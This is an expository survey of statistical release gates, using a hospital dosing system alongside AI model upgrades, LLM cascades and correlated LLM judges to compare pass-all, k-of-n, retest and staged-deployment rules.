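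The probability falls because the system has more parts that might be faulty, not because it undergoes more tests. If a twenty-component system had a 73% chance of being fully sound before testing, the same as the three-component system, it would have a 98% chance of being sound after passing. Dividing the same equipment into more parts for testing therefore does not make a pass less convincing.

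In *Familial inference*, Thompson, Forbes and colleagues (2023) base the decision directly on the probability of the null hypothesis given the data. Their null hypothesis is also that at least one of several possibilities holds, here that some measure of a typical value, such as the mean or the median, equals a given number. They set a loss of 20 for a wrong conclusion and 1 for leaving the question open, so they reject the null hypothesis only when its probability is below 5%, the same standard as the hospital's.

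This approach is difficult because the hospital needs to estimate how likely each component was to be sound before testing. If that probability were 0.5, even a three-component system would have only an 85% chance of being sound after passing, whereas at 0.99 a twenty-component system would have a 99% chance. Defenders of the error guarantee can point out that it holds whatever these probabilities are. The hospital can use it to limit how many faulty systems get through, but not to decide whether a system that passed is safe enough to install.

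Both calculations also assume that the tests measure the right thing. Rubin stresses that an error rate covers only chance variation in sampling. If the simulated orders leave out the drugs that cause most overdoses, an inadequate alarm can pass far more often than 5% of the time.

### Certifying a model upgrade slice by slice

Updating an AI model can raise its average accuracy while making it worse for one language or customer group. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) call each such group a slice and apply an intersection-union test to all the slices. The developer sets a tolerance for each slice, the largest drop in average score it will accept. It releases the new model only if a test for every slice shows, at level α, that any drop is within the tolerance. Otherwise it keeps the old model.

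Zhang and colleagues used a simulation to compare the intersection-union test with a rule under which developers release the new model unless a test detects harm. One slice had dropped by 0.022, just beyond the tolerance of 0.02. With 32 slices and 512 examples for each, developers who waited for evidence of harm released the model in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% under the intersection-union test. With a single slice, developers who waited for evidence of harm released it in 92.7% of trials. Their release rate was higher with 32 slices because their rule corrected for the number of slices, which made harm harder to detect.

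The same study measured how often the intersection-union test released a model that was slightly better than the old one on every slice.

| Examples per slice | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are for independent slices. With 32 slices and 512 examples, the release rate rose from 24% to 63% when half of the examples shared a source of random variation across slices, and to 96% when all of them did. When slices share variation, sound models tend to pass or fail all their tests together, so extra slices reduce power less.

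Zhang and colleagues guarantee that, over repeated attempts, the chance of releasing a model that exceeds any tolerance is at most α. They state that α is not the probability that a particular released model is harmful, and that it does not limit the share of released models that are harmful. If α were 5% and a developer submitted only harmful updates, at most 5% of them would be released, but every released update would be harmful.

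The guarantee requires the developer to choose the model, the slices and the tolerances before seeing the certification data. The examples within each slice must be independent and come from the population that the slice represents, but the slices may be related to one another. The general version of the test also requires known limits on the scores.

If a developer tests many candidate models and releases any that passes, a single wrong pass is enough to release a harmful model, so the developer has to correct for the number of candidates. In a simulation with 100 harmful candidates, testing each at the 5% level led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Dividing that level by 100 reduced the rate of harmful releases to 3.0%.

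Zhang and colleagues also tried the procedure on small models that recognise handwritten digits, treating each digit as a slice. In one version, further training on all ten digits raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. They submitted blends of the old and new models. Most of the blends were more accurate than the old model, but none passed in any of five runs. Each digit had only about 36 certification examples, so the margin of error was 0.41, while the tolerance was 0.03. If the old model recognised a digit more than 90% of the time, even a perfect model could not have passed.

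This method would need about 6,700 examples per digit to bring the margin below the tolerance, although a test that used the data better might need fewer. The procedure released no harmful models in these runs, but a developer who never updated anything would also release none.

### Certifying the stages of a model cascade

An intersection-union test does not divide α among its component tests, because it limits the chance that a faulty system passes. A developer that wants to limit the total number of errors across several stages, however, must divide its error budget among those stages. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, do this for cascades of language models, in which a cheap model answers a question if it is confident enough and otherwise passes it to a more expensive model.

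At most one stage accepts an answer to each question, so the stages' contributions to the overall rate of wrong accepted answers add up exactly. A stage that accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two of them wrong contributes 2%, although its own error rate is 20%. Sun and colleagues give each stage a share of the total budget and test the whole cascade on a separate set of n questions for each stage. If a stage accepts m wrong answers on its set, it passes when

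(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ its share of the budget.

Adding the 1s corrects for the limited sample by including one imaginary extra question that the stage gets wrong. The operator uses the cascade only if every stage passes, and otherwise uses a fallback chosen in advance.

This procedure keeps the expected rate of wrong accepted answers within the total budget, on average over the certification questions and a future question. It requires the operator to fix the cascade and its budgets before certification, and future questions to be exchangeable with the certification questions, meaning their order carries no information. A shift in the kinds of questions users ask could break exchangeability.

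Fallback answers count as zero loss in this calculation, even when they are wrong. An operator that always used the fallback would therefore meet any budget, however bad those answers were. The guarantee also averages over cascades that fail certification, so it does not limit the error rate among those that pass.

Sun and colleagues tested cascades of three models on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and sentence completions (HellaSwag). They tried to certify a separately chosen cascade at each of a range of budgets. The smallest budgets at which a cascade passed were 35% on MMLU, 30% on GSM8K and 40% on HellaSwag.

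Some cascades failed because one stage exceeded its share of the error budget, even though the total was within the budget. On the mathematics problems with a budget of 25%, the three stages' corrected error rates added up to 18%, but the last stage's rate was 0.0312, above its share of 0.0307. That stage had 11 wrong answers among 384 questions and would have passed with 10. On the sentence completions with a budget of 35%, the total was 32%, but the second stage exceeded its share. In a separate test of 300 questions, the rejected cascades had error rates of 21% and 30%, both within their total budgets.

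A check on the total would have passed both cascades, just as the hospital accepts more good systems when it adds up failure probabilities than when it gives each component a fixed share. However, separate checks show the operator which stage to improve, and they were not always harder to pass. On the exam questions, the lowest budget at which the separate checks passed was 35%, compared with 45% for a method that checked only the total, although the two methods had selected different cascades.

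At a budget of 45%, the cascade was certified on all three benchmarks, but the middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper on each of them.

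## How many repeated checks of one requirement should have to agree

An intersection-union test stops a release after one failed test because each test covers a different component, and any failed component causes the whole loss. When several checks cover the same component, a failed check is only evidence that the component has failed, and passes on the other checks may outweigh it.

Suppose three teams independently check the dosing system's alarm, and the hospital already knows that the calculator and the record link work. Each team approves 90% of acceptable alarms and 20% of unacceptable ones. Of the alarms suppliers submit, 10% are unacceptable. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is acceptable after each set of verdicts.

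| Approvals out of three | Probability that the alarm is acceptable |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.958 |
| 1 | 0.388 |
| 0 | 0.017 |

With two approvals and one rejection, the probability that the alarm is acceptable is above the release threshold of 0.95, so the hospital should install it. Suppose instead that the three checks had the same error rates but covered the calculator, the link and the alarm, one each, and that each component had a 10% prior chance of being unacceptable. The same verdicts would then leave a probability of only 0.50 that all three are acceptable.

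### Approval in series and in parallel

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organisation's errors depend on how it arranges its reviewers. In their model, reviewers judge projects that may be good or bad and tell one another only whether they approve. In a *hierarchy*, reviewers work in series. The second reviewer sees only the projects the first has approved, and the organisation accepts a project only if both approve it. In a *polyarchy*, they work in parallel, so a project that one reviewer rejects can go to the other, and one approval is enough.

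If each reviewer approves a project with probability p, a hierarchy accepts it with probability p² and a polyarchy with probability p(2 − p). The second probability is larger whenever 0 < p < 1, so a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

Sah and Stiglitz, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), explain the choice between a hierarchy and a polyarchy by looking at split decisions. A hierarchy requires both reviewers to approve a project and a polyarchy requires only one, so the two differ only when the reviewers disagree. A polyarchy is therefore better only if projects with split decisions are worth accepting on average. With two of the hospital's checks, a split decision leaves a probability of 0.835 that the alarm is acceptable. Installing it would still have an expected value of −2.30, so the hospital should require both approvals.

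*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) also models committees that approve a project when at least k of their n members do. A hierarchy gives the same verdicts as a committee that requires unanimity, and a polyarchy gives the same verdicts as one that requires a single approval. The committee costs more in both cases because every member reviews every project.

### The expected loss of a k-of-n rule

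The expected loss of a k-of-n rule, measured in units of the loss from rejecting every good case, is

false-rejection rate + κ × false-release rate.

The false-rejection rate is the share of acceptable alarms that the hospital withholds, and the false-release rate is the share of unacceptable ones that it installs. The weight κ (kappa) is the prior odds of a bad case multiplied by the ratio of the two error costs. With 10% of alarms unacceptable and a false release 19 times as costly as a false rejection,

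κ = (0.10 / 0.90) × 19 = 2.11.

If 20% were unacceptable, κ would be 4.75.

| Approvals required | False-rejection rate | False-release rate | Loss at κ = 2.11 | Loss at κ = 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.1% | 48.8% | 1.03 | 2.32 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.8% | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Requiring unanimity is better than requiring a majority only if κ is above about 2.53. Here κ is 2.11, so the majority rule is better. A false release is 19 times as bad as a false rejection, but acceptable alarms are nine times as common as unacceptable ones. The hospital should require all three approvals if the share of unacceptable alarms rose from 10% to above about 12%, or if a false release were more than about 23 times as bad as a false rejection.

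Adding a check with a veto can make the hospital worse off. The average value per alarm is 0.653 when the hospital has two checks and requires both to approve. Adding a third check and requiring all three to approve lowers the value to 0.641, because the third check blocks alarms that are still worth installing after two approvals. With three checks and a majority rule, the value is 0.677.

Sah and Stiglitz derive a condition for when unanimity is best. If g is the probability that a check approves a good case and b the probability that it approves a bad one, the committee should require all n approvals when

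κ ≥ (g / b)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − g) / (1 − b).

The right-hand side is the probability that a good case gets exactly one rejection, divided by the same probability for a bad case. For the hospital's checks, it is 0.56 with two checks, 2.53 with three, 11.4 with four and 51.3 with five. Each additional check therefore multiplies the κ needed for unanimity by 4.5. Sah and Stiglitz also show that a committee of fixed size should require more approvals when κ is higher.

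Requiring unanimity is therefore best only when the number of checks falls in a narrow range. Suppose a false release caused 900 times as much loss as a false rejection, so that κ was 100. With three checks, the hospital should reject every alarm, because even three approvals are only 91 times as likely for a good alarm as for a bad one. With four or five checks, it should require unanimity. With six, it should accept an alarm even if it fails one check.

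In *Optimal Sequential Decision Architectures and the Robustness of Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Koh (2005) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where each review has a cost. Requiring unanimity and requiring only one approval are each optimal only under stringent conditions, and larger organisations can almost always do better with a less extreme rule. Koh notes that Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (2001) found that a small change in the number of reviewers usually makes either rule suboptimal.

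These results assume each check's error rates are fixed. They would not hold if reviewers judged differently because they knew the hospital required unanimity.

### Checks that make the same mistakes

The calculations also assume that the checks err independently. Suppose that for half of the unacceptable alarms, all three teams reach the same verdict because they use the same simulated orders. Each team still approves 20% of unacceptable alarms, but all three now approve

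0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4%

of them, which is 13 times the previous rate of 0.8%. Under a majority rule, the false-release rate rises only from 10.4% to 15.2%. Unanimity gives strong protection when a bad alarm has to get past three separate checks, but an alarm that gets past one of three identical checks gets past them all.

Shared errors can change the best rule in either direction, depending on which alarms they affect.

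| Alarms for which half of verdicts are shared | κ above which unanimity beats a majority |
|---|---|
| None | 2.53 |
| Unacceptable alarms only | 5.06 |
| Acceptable alarms only | 1.27 |
| Both | 2.53 |

If the teams share errors only on acceptable alarms, they wrongly reject the same alarms more often. Requiring unanimity then causes fewer false rejections, and at a κ of 2.11 the hospital should require all three approvals. If the teams share errors equally on acceptable and unacceptable alarms, the losses are higher but the best rule is the same as before. The hospital therefore needs to know separately how often the teams err together on acceptable alarms and on unacceptable ones.

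Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove a more general version of this result. In their model, each check has an underlying score and approves a case if the score is on the right side of a cutoff. Part of the score is common to all the checks, and the rest is specific to each one. The correlation between these scores is the *latent correlation*. The false-release rate under unanimity rises as the latent correlation for bad cases rises. As that correlation approaches 1, every k-of-n rule for a fixed number of checks behaves like a single check.

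Correlation also limits how much adding checks can reduce error. Sah and Stiglitz point out that enough independent reviewers could eliminate errors, and that only the cost of review prevents this. But if each check is right 80% of the time and the latent correlation is 0.6, Li and Hai's formula implies that a majority vote of infinitely many checks would still be wrong 14% of the time.

### How often language models err together

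Developers increasingly use several language models to check the same answer or piece of code, and researchers have measured how independent these checks are. A common summary is the effective number of independent votes,

n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 for nine models, which gives 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

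*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten models provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agree. Using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the errors the models shared. A hospital that asked ten models to check its alarm could therefore overestimate how much evidence their agreement provides, even if the models came from different companies.

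Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, finding errors in mathematical solutions, reviewing code, and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Asking the same model again added almost nothing, as a majority of three answers reduced the loss by only 0.001. The median latent correlation between a model's repeated answers was 1.00. Between open-weight models from different families, the average latent correlation was 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. A latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41 between the votes themselves when they split evenly, so these results are close to those for the nine judges.

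They then estimated each model's error rates and correlations from half the items, chose a voting rule, and measured its loss on the other half. κ ranged from 0.25 to 4, and the table shows average losses multiplied by 100.

| How the committee chose its rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| Minimised expected loss, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Minimised expected loss, allowing for correlated errors | 50.77 |

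About four fifths of the improvement came from choosing the number of required approvals to suit the possible losses. Modelling the correlations reduced the loss by a further 1.73 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.33), although it changed the chosen rule in 41% of cases. A developer without data on correlations can therefore still gain from replacing a default majority rule with one based on κ.

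None of the committees did very well. If the five values of κ count equally, a decision-maker who ignored the votes and either accepted or rejected everything could achieve an average loss of 75. The models had to answer in one word, with the commercial models' reasoning modes switched off, so models that reasoned before answering might have done better. Because κ never exceeded 4, the comparison covers few decisions where a false release is far more serious than a false rejection.

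### When unanimous approval is a bad sign

A case with more approvals is usually more likely to be good. This can fail if bad cases are sometimes more likely than good ones to produce perfect agreement.

Suppose the hospital tests alarms on ten independent sets of dangerous orders. An acceptable alarm passes each test 90% of the time. Four fifths of unacceptable alarms pass each test 20% of the time. The other fifth have a fault that makes them sound for every order, safe or dangerous, so they pass all ten tests but are useless in practice. If 10% of alarms are unacceptable, an alarm that passes all ten tests is acceptable with probability 0.94, which is below the release threshold. An alarm that passes exactly nine is almost certain to be acceptable, because it can't have that fault.

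Rejecting alarms with perfect scores would be a poor solution, because about a third of acceptable alarms pass all ten tests. The hospital should add some safe orders, which would reveal the fault directly.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse this effect in *Too good to be true* for archaeological evidence, legal evidence and tests of whether a number is prime, which matter in cryptography. They show that even a low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very hard to reach, and that growing agreement can eventually reduce it. They also find that some analyses of prime-number tests underestimate the rate of false negatives by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

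Li and Hai find a similar reversal in their model when errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones. In their example, nine reviewers each approve 75% of good cases and 25% of bad ones, and unanimous approval is weaker evidence of quality than eight approvals. No k-of-n rule can correct for this, because any rule that accepts eight approvals also accepts nine. Their measurements do not show that the reversal is common, though. The average correlations on good and bad cases were nearly equal, and when they are exactly equal in the model, each extra approval makes the case more likely to be good.

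### How strict a model release gate should be

A developer choosing among versions of an AI model may run many automated tests and release only the versions that pass enough of them. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, calculates how many passes this release gate should require. The gate has to reach a target *precision*, the probability that a version that passes the gate is acceptable. Pollanen recommends the lowest number of passes that reaches the target, because requiring more would reject more of the acceptable versions.

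In the main example, there are 100 unacceptable versions for every acceptable one. Each test passes 30% of unacceptable versions and fails 5% of acceptable ones, and the target precision is 99%. With 20 independent tests, requiring at least 15 passes reaches the target and keeps almost all acceptable versions, whereas requiring all 20 keeps only 36% of them.

Correlation makes the target much harder to reach. With a latent correlation of 0.3, even requiring a version to pass all 20 tests gives a precision of only 86%. The developer then has to add tests, and the table shows how many are needed if a version must pass them all.

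| Latent correlation | Tests needed for 99% precision | Acceptable versions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

In this model, adding tests to a pass-all gate can bring precision as close to 100% as the developer wants, but the share of acceptable versions that pass shrinks towards zero. A developer who looked only at precision would always choose the strictest gate. Pollanen's proof that stricter gates are more precise assumes the same latent correlation for good and bad versions, so it does not cover cases like the alarm that sounds for every order.

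Misjudging the correlation can matter more than the choice of gate. In a second example, a developer runs 12 tests on each of 500 versions, ten of which are acceptable. If the latent correlation is 0.2, requiring all 12 passes gives a precision of 94%, and 0.4 unacceptable versions are expected to get through. If the correlation is 0.4, the precision falls to 62%, and 4.3 are expected to get through. Neither precision reaches the hospital's release threshold of 95%, let alone 99%.

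Developers can't estimate the correlation from an ordinary leaderboard. Good models tend to pass most tests and bad ones tend to fail them, so results for a mixture of the two look correlated even if the tests err independently. Pollanen therefore recommends estimating the correlation separately for versions already known to be acceptable and unacceptable. A developer can also certify a gate directly from data, but this takes a lot of data. In the first example, a developer who was choosing among 20 gates and could show that the gate lets through at least 30% of acceptable versions would need to test about 221,000 unacceptable versions and have none pass.

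A precision target also differs from the release threshold, because precision is an average over all the versions that pass. With 20 independent tests and a requirement of 15 passes, precision is above 99%, but a version that passes exactly 15 has only a 0.38 probability of being acceptable. Versions with more passes raise the average. If every released version must have a probability of being acceptable above 0.95, the developer should require 16 passes, and for a threshold of 0.99, 17. Requiring 17 would still keep 98% of acceptable versions. Pollanen's rule suits a developer who has promised a certain overall reliability, but one who wants to minimise expected loss should check the probability that a version that only just passes is acceptable.

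All of these figures are calculated from assumed error rates, and Pollanen did not measure any real release process. The model also uses the same error rates for every test and the same correlation for every pair of tests.

### Several checks of several requirements

Pollanen's tests are all imperfect measures of one criterion. Pollanen warns that a k-of-n rule does not let a developer waive requirements that are each mandatory, which belong in separate checks that must all pass.

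For the dosing system, requiring two approvals out of three for each component, and then requiring every component to pass, is consistent with the warning but is not the best rule. Suppose three teams check each of the three components, with the same error rates as before. Each component has a 10% chance of being unacceptable, independently of the others, and all the checks err independently.

| Rule for the nine checks | Sound systems released | Faulty systems released | Average value per system |
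|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three for every component | 92% | 8.9% | 0.210 |
| All nine | 39% | 0.4% | 0.263 |
| At most one failed check in total | 77% | 5.2% | 0.296 |

A majority was the best rule when the hospital was deciding only about the alarm. With three uncertain components, it gives a lower average value than requiring all nine approvals, because a system can pass with one failed check on each component, and the doubt from those failures adds up. After one failed check, the joint probability that all three components are acceptable is 0.956, just above the threshold. After two, it is 0.917 if the failures are on different components and 0.387 if they are on the same one, so the hospital should withhold the system in either case.

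## How order, repair and earlier results change a staged decision

So far the hospital has had all its test results before deciding. In practice, results often arrive one at a time. The hospital can stop testing early, send a component back for repair, or install the system on one ward and watch what happens.

### The cheapest order of tests

Under a pass-all rule, the hospital can stop testing as soon as one component fails, because a single failure is enough to reject the deployment. The order of the tests therefore changes the cost of testing but not the verdict.

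Suppose test i costs cᵢ and fails with probability qᵢ, independently of the others, and compare two tests, i and j, that come one after the other. If i comes first, the hospital always pays cᵢ but pays cⱼ only when i passes, so the two tests cost cᵢ + (1 − qᵢ)cⱼ on average. In the other order they cost cⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)cᵢ. Putting i first is cheaper when

cᵢ / qᵢ < cⱼ / qⱼ.

Swapping the two tests doesn't change what the hospital spends on the others. The hospital therefore spends the least if it runs the tests in order of cost divided by failure probability, starting with the lowest.

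Suppose the calculator's test takes 2 days of staff time and fails 2% of the time, the link's takes 6 days and fails 20% of the time, and the alarm's takes 12 days and fails 30% of the time. The ratios of staff days to failure probability are 100, 30 and 40.

| Order of tests | Average staff days |
|---|---|
| Link, alarm, calculator (lowest ratio first) | 16.7 |
| Calculator, link, alarm (cheapest first) | 17.3 |
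| Alarm, link, calculator (likeliest failure first) | 17.3 |
| All three tests, whatever the results | 20.0 |

*Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews two decades of work on this kind of problem. When one pass is enough, as with two back-up alarms, the tester should instead start with the test that has the lowest ratio of cost to *pass* probability. For a two-of-three rule, the best next test is one that ranks in the first two places both by this ratio and by the ratio of cost to fail probability. If test results depend on one another, finding the cheapest order is NP-complete even for a pass-all rule, so no known method is fast on every large problem. A fast method can still guarantee an expected cost at most four times the minimum.

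Other work relaxes the remaining assumptions. *Optimal sequential inspections of reliability systems subject to parallel-chain precedence constraints* (1999) covers cases where some inspections must come before others. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) covers cases where the tester does not know the failure probabilities exactly. For tests of equal cost, it gives a method whose worst-case cost is within a constant factor of the best possible.

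Stopping early also has disadvantages. If three teams could work at once, a sound system would be ready after 12 days instead of 20. And if the supplier is going to repair the system, the hospital needs to know about every fault. If the hospital stops testing at a failed link, it won't find out about a faulty alarm until the next round.

### Whether later stages should use earlier scores

By the time the hospital tests the alarm, it already has a score for the calculator. Van der Linden and Vos distinguish two ways to treat such earlier scores. In their example, an institution first selects people for a treatment, such as a course, and later decides whether they have mastered the material. A *strong rule* bases the second decision on the second test alone, while a *weak rule* also uses the scores from the first.

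They prove that, under mild conditions on the score distributions and utilities, weak rules are always compensatory, meaning that a higher score on the first test lowers the score a person needs on the second. The reasoning is easiest to follow when a higher earlier score is evidence of higher true ability later and the value of passing someone rises with that ability.

The two-component system used to illustrate Lord's result, in which the true scores have a correlation of 0.5, shows how large the effect is. Suppose true scores average 93, three points above the requirement, and the hospital wants a 95% chance that the alarm meets the requirement.

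| Calculator's observed score | Score the alarm needs |
|---|---|
| 90 | 93.0 |
| 93 | 92.5 |
| 96 | 91.9 |
| 99 | 91.4 |

A strong rule that ignored the calculator altogether would set the alarm's cutoff at 92.6 for every system.

The alarm still has to pass, and its true score still has to be 90. The calculator's score changes only how much evidence the hospital needs from the alarm's own test, so the result applies even when every stage is required.

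Under a joint limit, the less certain we are of the calculator, the more certain we need to be of the alarm, even if the two components are independent. This relationship can reverse if the scores are negatively related. For example, if a supplier perfected its calculator by taking engineers off the alarm, a very high calculator score would be a reason to test the alarm more strictly.

Medical examinations provide some evidence that earlier scores are informative. *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions* (McManus and Ludka, 2012) analysed the examination for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians, which has two written parts and a clinical one. A candidate's first-attempt mark on Part 1 strongly predicted their first-attempt mark on each later part. A weak rule could use that information.

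Examiners have reasons not to use it, though. Under a weak rule, two candidates with identical answers in the clinical part could get different verdicts because of their marks on a written paper they sat years earlier. The colleges have moved towards more separate requirements. In late 2010 they began to require a pass in each of seven clinical skills, where previously a total score had been enough.

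### Retesting a component that has failed

Suppliers rarely give up after one failure. Suppose a faulty alarm has a 10% chance of slipping through each test, and the hospital lets the supplier try up to five times. If the attempts are independent and nobody repairs the alarm, it passes at least once with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41.

| Policy on retests | Chance that a faulty alarm passes |
|---|---|
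| One attempt | 10% |
| Up to two attempts | 19% |
| Up to five attempts | 41% |
| Up to five, with the chance of slipping through halved each time | 18% |
| No limit, but passes must outnumber failures | 11% |

The 41% already assumes a fresh test each time, so using fresh test orders does not lower it. Fresh orders still matter because, if the hospital reused the same 200, the supplier could correct the alarm only for the orders it had missed, and a faulty alarm would then be almost sure to pass. *When another assessment attempt is bad for progress* describes the same danger when examiners reuse questions from a bank, since a candidate who keeps returning is increasingly likely to see familiar ones.

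The last policy in the table works because it counts failures as evidence. Suppose 90% of alarms are acceptable before testing, and each test passes an acceptable alarm 90% of the time and an unacceptable one 10% of the time. One pass raises the probability that the alarm is acceptable to 0.988. One failure followed by one pass leaves it at 0.90, below the release threshold, because the two results cancel out. A second pass would then raise it to 0.988.

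To find how often a faulty alarm gets through, let h be its chance of ever getting one pass ahead. It either passes at once, with probability 0.1, or fails and then has to gain two passes, one after the other. So

h = 0.1 + 0.9h²,

and the relevant solution is h = 1/9, or 11%. An acceptable alarm gets ahead within five attempts 99.6% of the time, so the policy costs the hospital very little.

If the supplier actually repairs the alarm, the calculation changes because the earlier failures concern an old version. After one failure, the probability that the alarm is acceptable is 0.50. If the repair removes a fault with probability r and never introduces one, that probability rises to 0.50 + 0.50r. A single pass on a fresh test then raises it to at least 0.95 if r is at least about 0.36. The hospital therefore needs to know how often the supplier's repairs work to decide how strict the retest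 should be.

McManus and Ludka asked the equivalent question about doctors: have those who pass on a later attempt improved, or were they just lucky? Their data covered 70,856 attempts at Part 1, which candidates could take as often as they liked, and one person took it 26 times. A typical candidate's marks on the second, third and fourth attempts were about 4, 7 and 9 percentage points above the first, and candidates were still improving at the tenth.

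McManus and Ludka found little support for a fixed limit on attempts, such as the six that the UK's medical regulator had suggested. But some candidates' performance appeared to level off below the pass mark, and each further attempt gives them another chance to pass by luck. The researchers suggest a pass mark that rises with each attempt, but leave open how fast it should rise.

Refusing all retests would also cause losses. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* examines three tests that students had to pass. An estimated 2.3% of students fell short of the requirements in at least one subject, but 5.3% failed, so most of those who failed had met the requirements. On each test separately, about 60–65% of those who failed would have passed an equivalent repeat.

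As a further safeguard, a 1993 court decision against Barr Laboratories requires US drug manufacturers to investigate a result outside the specification before they retest, RAPS reports. The investigation can show whether the batch or the measurement was faulty, which repeating the test until the batch passes can't do.

### Repairs that undo earlier approvals

A repair to one component can also change another that has already passed. If the supplier fixes the alarm by making the record link send data more often, the hospital will install a different link from the one it approved.

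Besanson studied this problem in software that checks stock orders from an AI agent. One check looks for bad data and replaces a corrupted unit cost with a trusted value. Two others compare the order's value with the agent's spending authority and with the remaining budget. In one case, the authority check had approved an order worth 31.06 at the corrupted price, below the agent's limit of 35.54. At the corrected price, the order was worth 40.02, which was above the limit.

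In a scenario that Besanson built to produce such cases, running each check once let through 239 orders that broke a limit, out of 10,164 decisions. Repairing the order first and then re-running every check on the final version let none through in any of 30 simulated runs. Besanson deliberately set the limits between the old and new order values, so these results show that the failure can happen but not how often it happens in real companies.

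The re-run is necessary because an approval applies only to the version that was checked. Besanson allows a check to keep its earlier result if the repair cannot affect its inputs, but when nobody is sure what the repair affects, every check should run again. The guarantee also assumes that checks give the same result for the same input, that the repairs eventually end, and that nothing changes between the last check and the action.

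The sequence of repairs can also change the outcome. Besanson added a second repair, which cuts an order down to fit the budget, and compared the two sequences on a grid of 243 combinations of quantities, prices and budgets. The outcomes differed at 86 of these combinations and at 150 of 200 further points off the grid.

Suppose the agent wants 10 units, the budget is 100, and the recorded price is 8 but the true price is 20. If the software corrects the price first, the order comes to 200, and the budget check then cuts it to 5 units. If the software checks the budget first, the order appears to cost 80, so it stays at 10 units and costs 200 once the price is corrected.

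Re-running the budget check at the end would catch that order, but it would not catch an order that had been cut too far. If the recorded price were 50, cutting the order before correcting the price would leave 2 units, worth 40 at the correct price. Every check would pass, although the agent could have bought 5 units. Besanson recommends specifying the sequence of repairs in the policy, but warns that with three or more repairs, a later one may make an earlier one necessary again.

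Earlier approvals can also corrupt later repairs. Besanson's software takes replacement prices from recently approved records, so a wrong but plausible price that no check detects may later replace another price. This happened about 15 times per run with daily orders. When the software waited for three consistent approvals before reusing a value, the figure fell to 0.2.

Re-running everything is easy for software checks that take milliseconds, but it may be impossible for evidence that takes years to collect. Researchers have studied how much of a self-driving car's record can count towards a new version. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example in which a car has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, and its assessors are 80% confident that the next version is safer. To claim with 95% confidence that the new version is 100 times safer than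 human drivers, they still need another 69 million miles. The calculation is deliberately cautious because miles driven in the old version, however many, cannot show that the change was harmless.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a modest benefit from old evidence when a car moves to new operating conditions. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, cautious confidence in the car's safety is 0.844 with no earlier record. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it to 0.899, and further old evidence adds little.

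### Limited and reversible release

The hospital can also release the system in stages. A supervised trial can have a much lower ratio of loss to benefit than a full release, and therefore a much lower release threshold.

| Release | Loss relative to benefit | Release threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One ward, with pharmacists checking every dose | 1 | 0.5 |
| The whole hospital, without those checks | 19 | 0.95 |
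| Every hospital in the region, with no quick way to withdraw | 199 | 0.995 |

A system with a 0.90 probability of being acceptable is therefore good enough for the ward and for nothing larger.

The threshold falls only if the loss shrinks by a larger factor than the benefit, as it does when pharmacists catch wrong doses or when staff can switch the system off after the first sign of trouble. If the hospital installed the system on one of its 20 wards without extra checks, it might cut both the benefit and the loss by a factor of 20, and the threshold would still be 0.95.

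Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, propose such an exchange, in which developers would need less confidence at first deployment if they accepted stricter requirements for monitoring the cars in use, alongside sound engineering and a strong safety culture. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related method called confidence bootstrapping. It ties each stage of deployment to a cautious estimate of the chance of driving without failure for a set future period, and that estimate improves as safe driving accumulates.

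### The value of waiting

A ward trial also provides information, which can make it worthwhile even for a system already above the release threshold. Suppose the trial detects 80% of faulty systems, and the delay reduces the value of a sound system from 1 to 0.9. A faulty system causes a loss of 0.1 during the trial, and a further 19 if the trial misses the fault and the hospital then installs the system everywhere.

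| Probability of being acceptable | Install everywhere now | Trial first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | −4.00 | −0.30 | Withhold |
| 0.90 | −1.00 | 0.42 | Trial |
| 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.76 | Trial |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.90 | Install now |

The trial is the best choice between about 0.81 and 0.993. The original threshold of 0.95 lies inside this range because it comes from comparing installing the system with never installing it, without the option of finding out more first.

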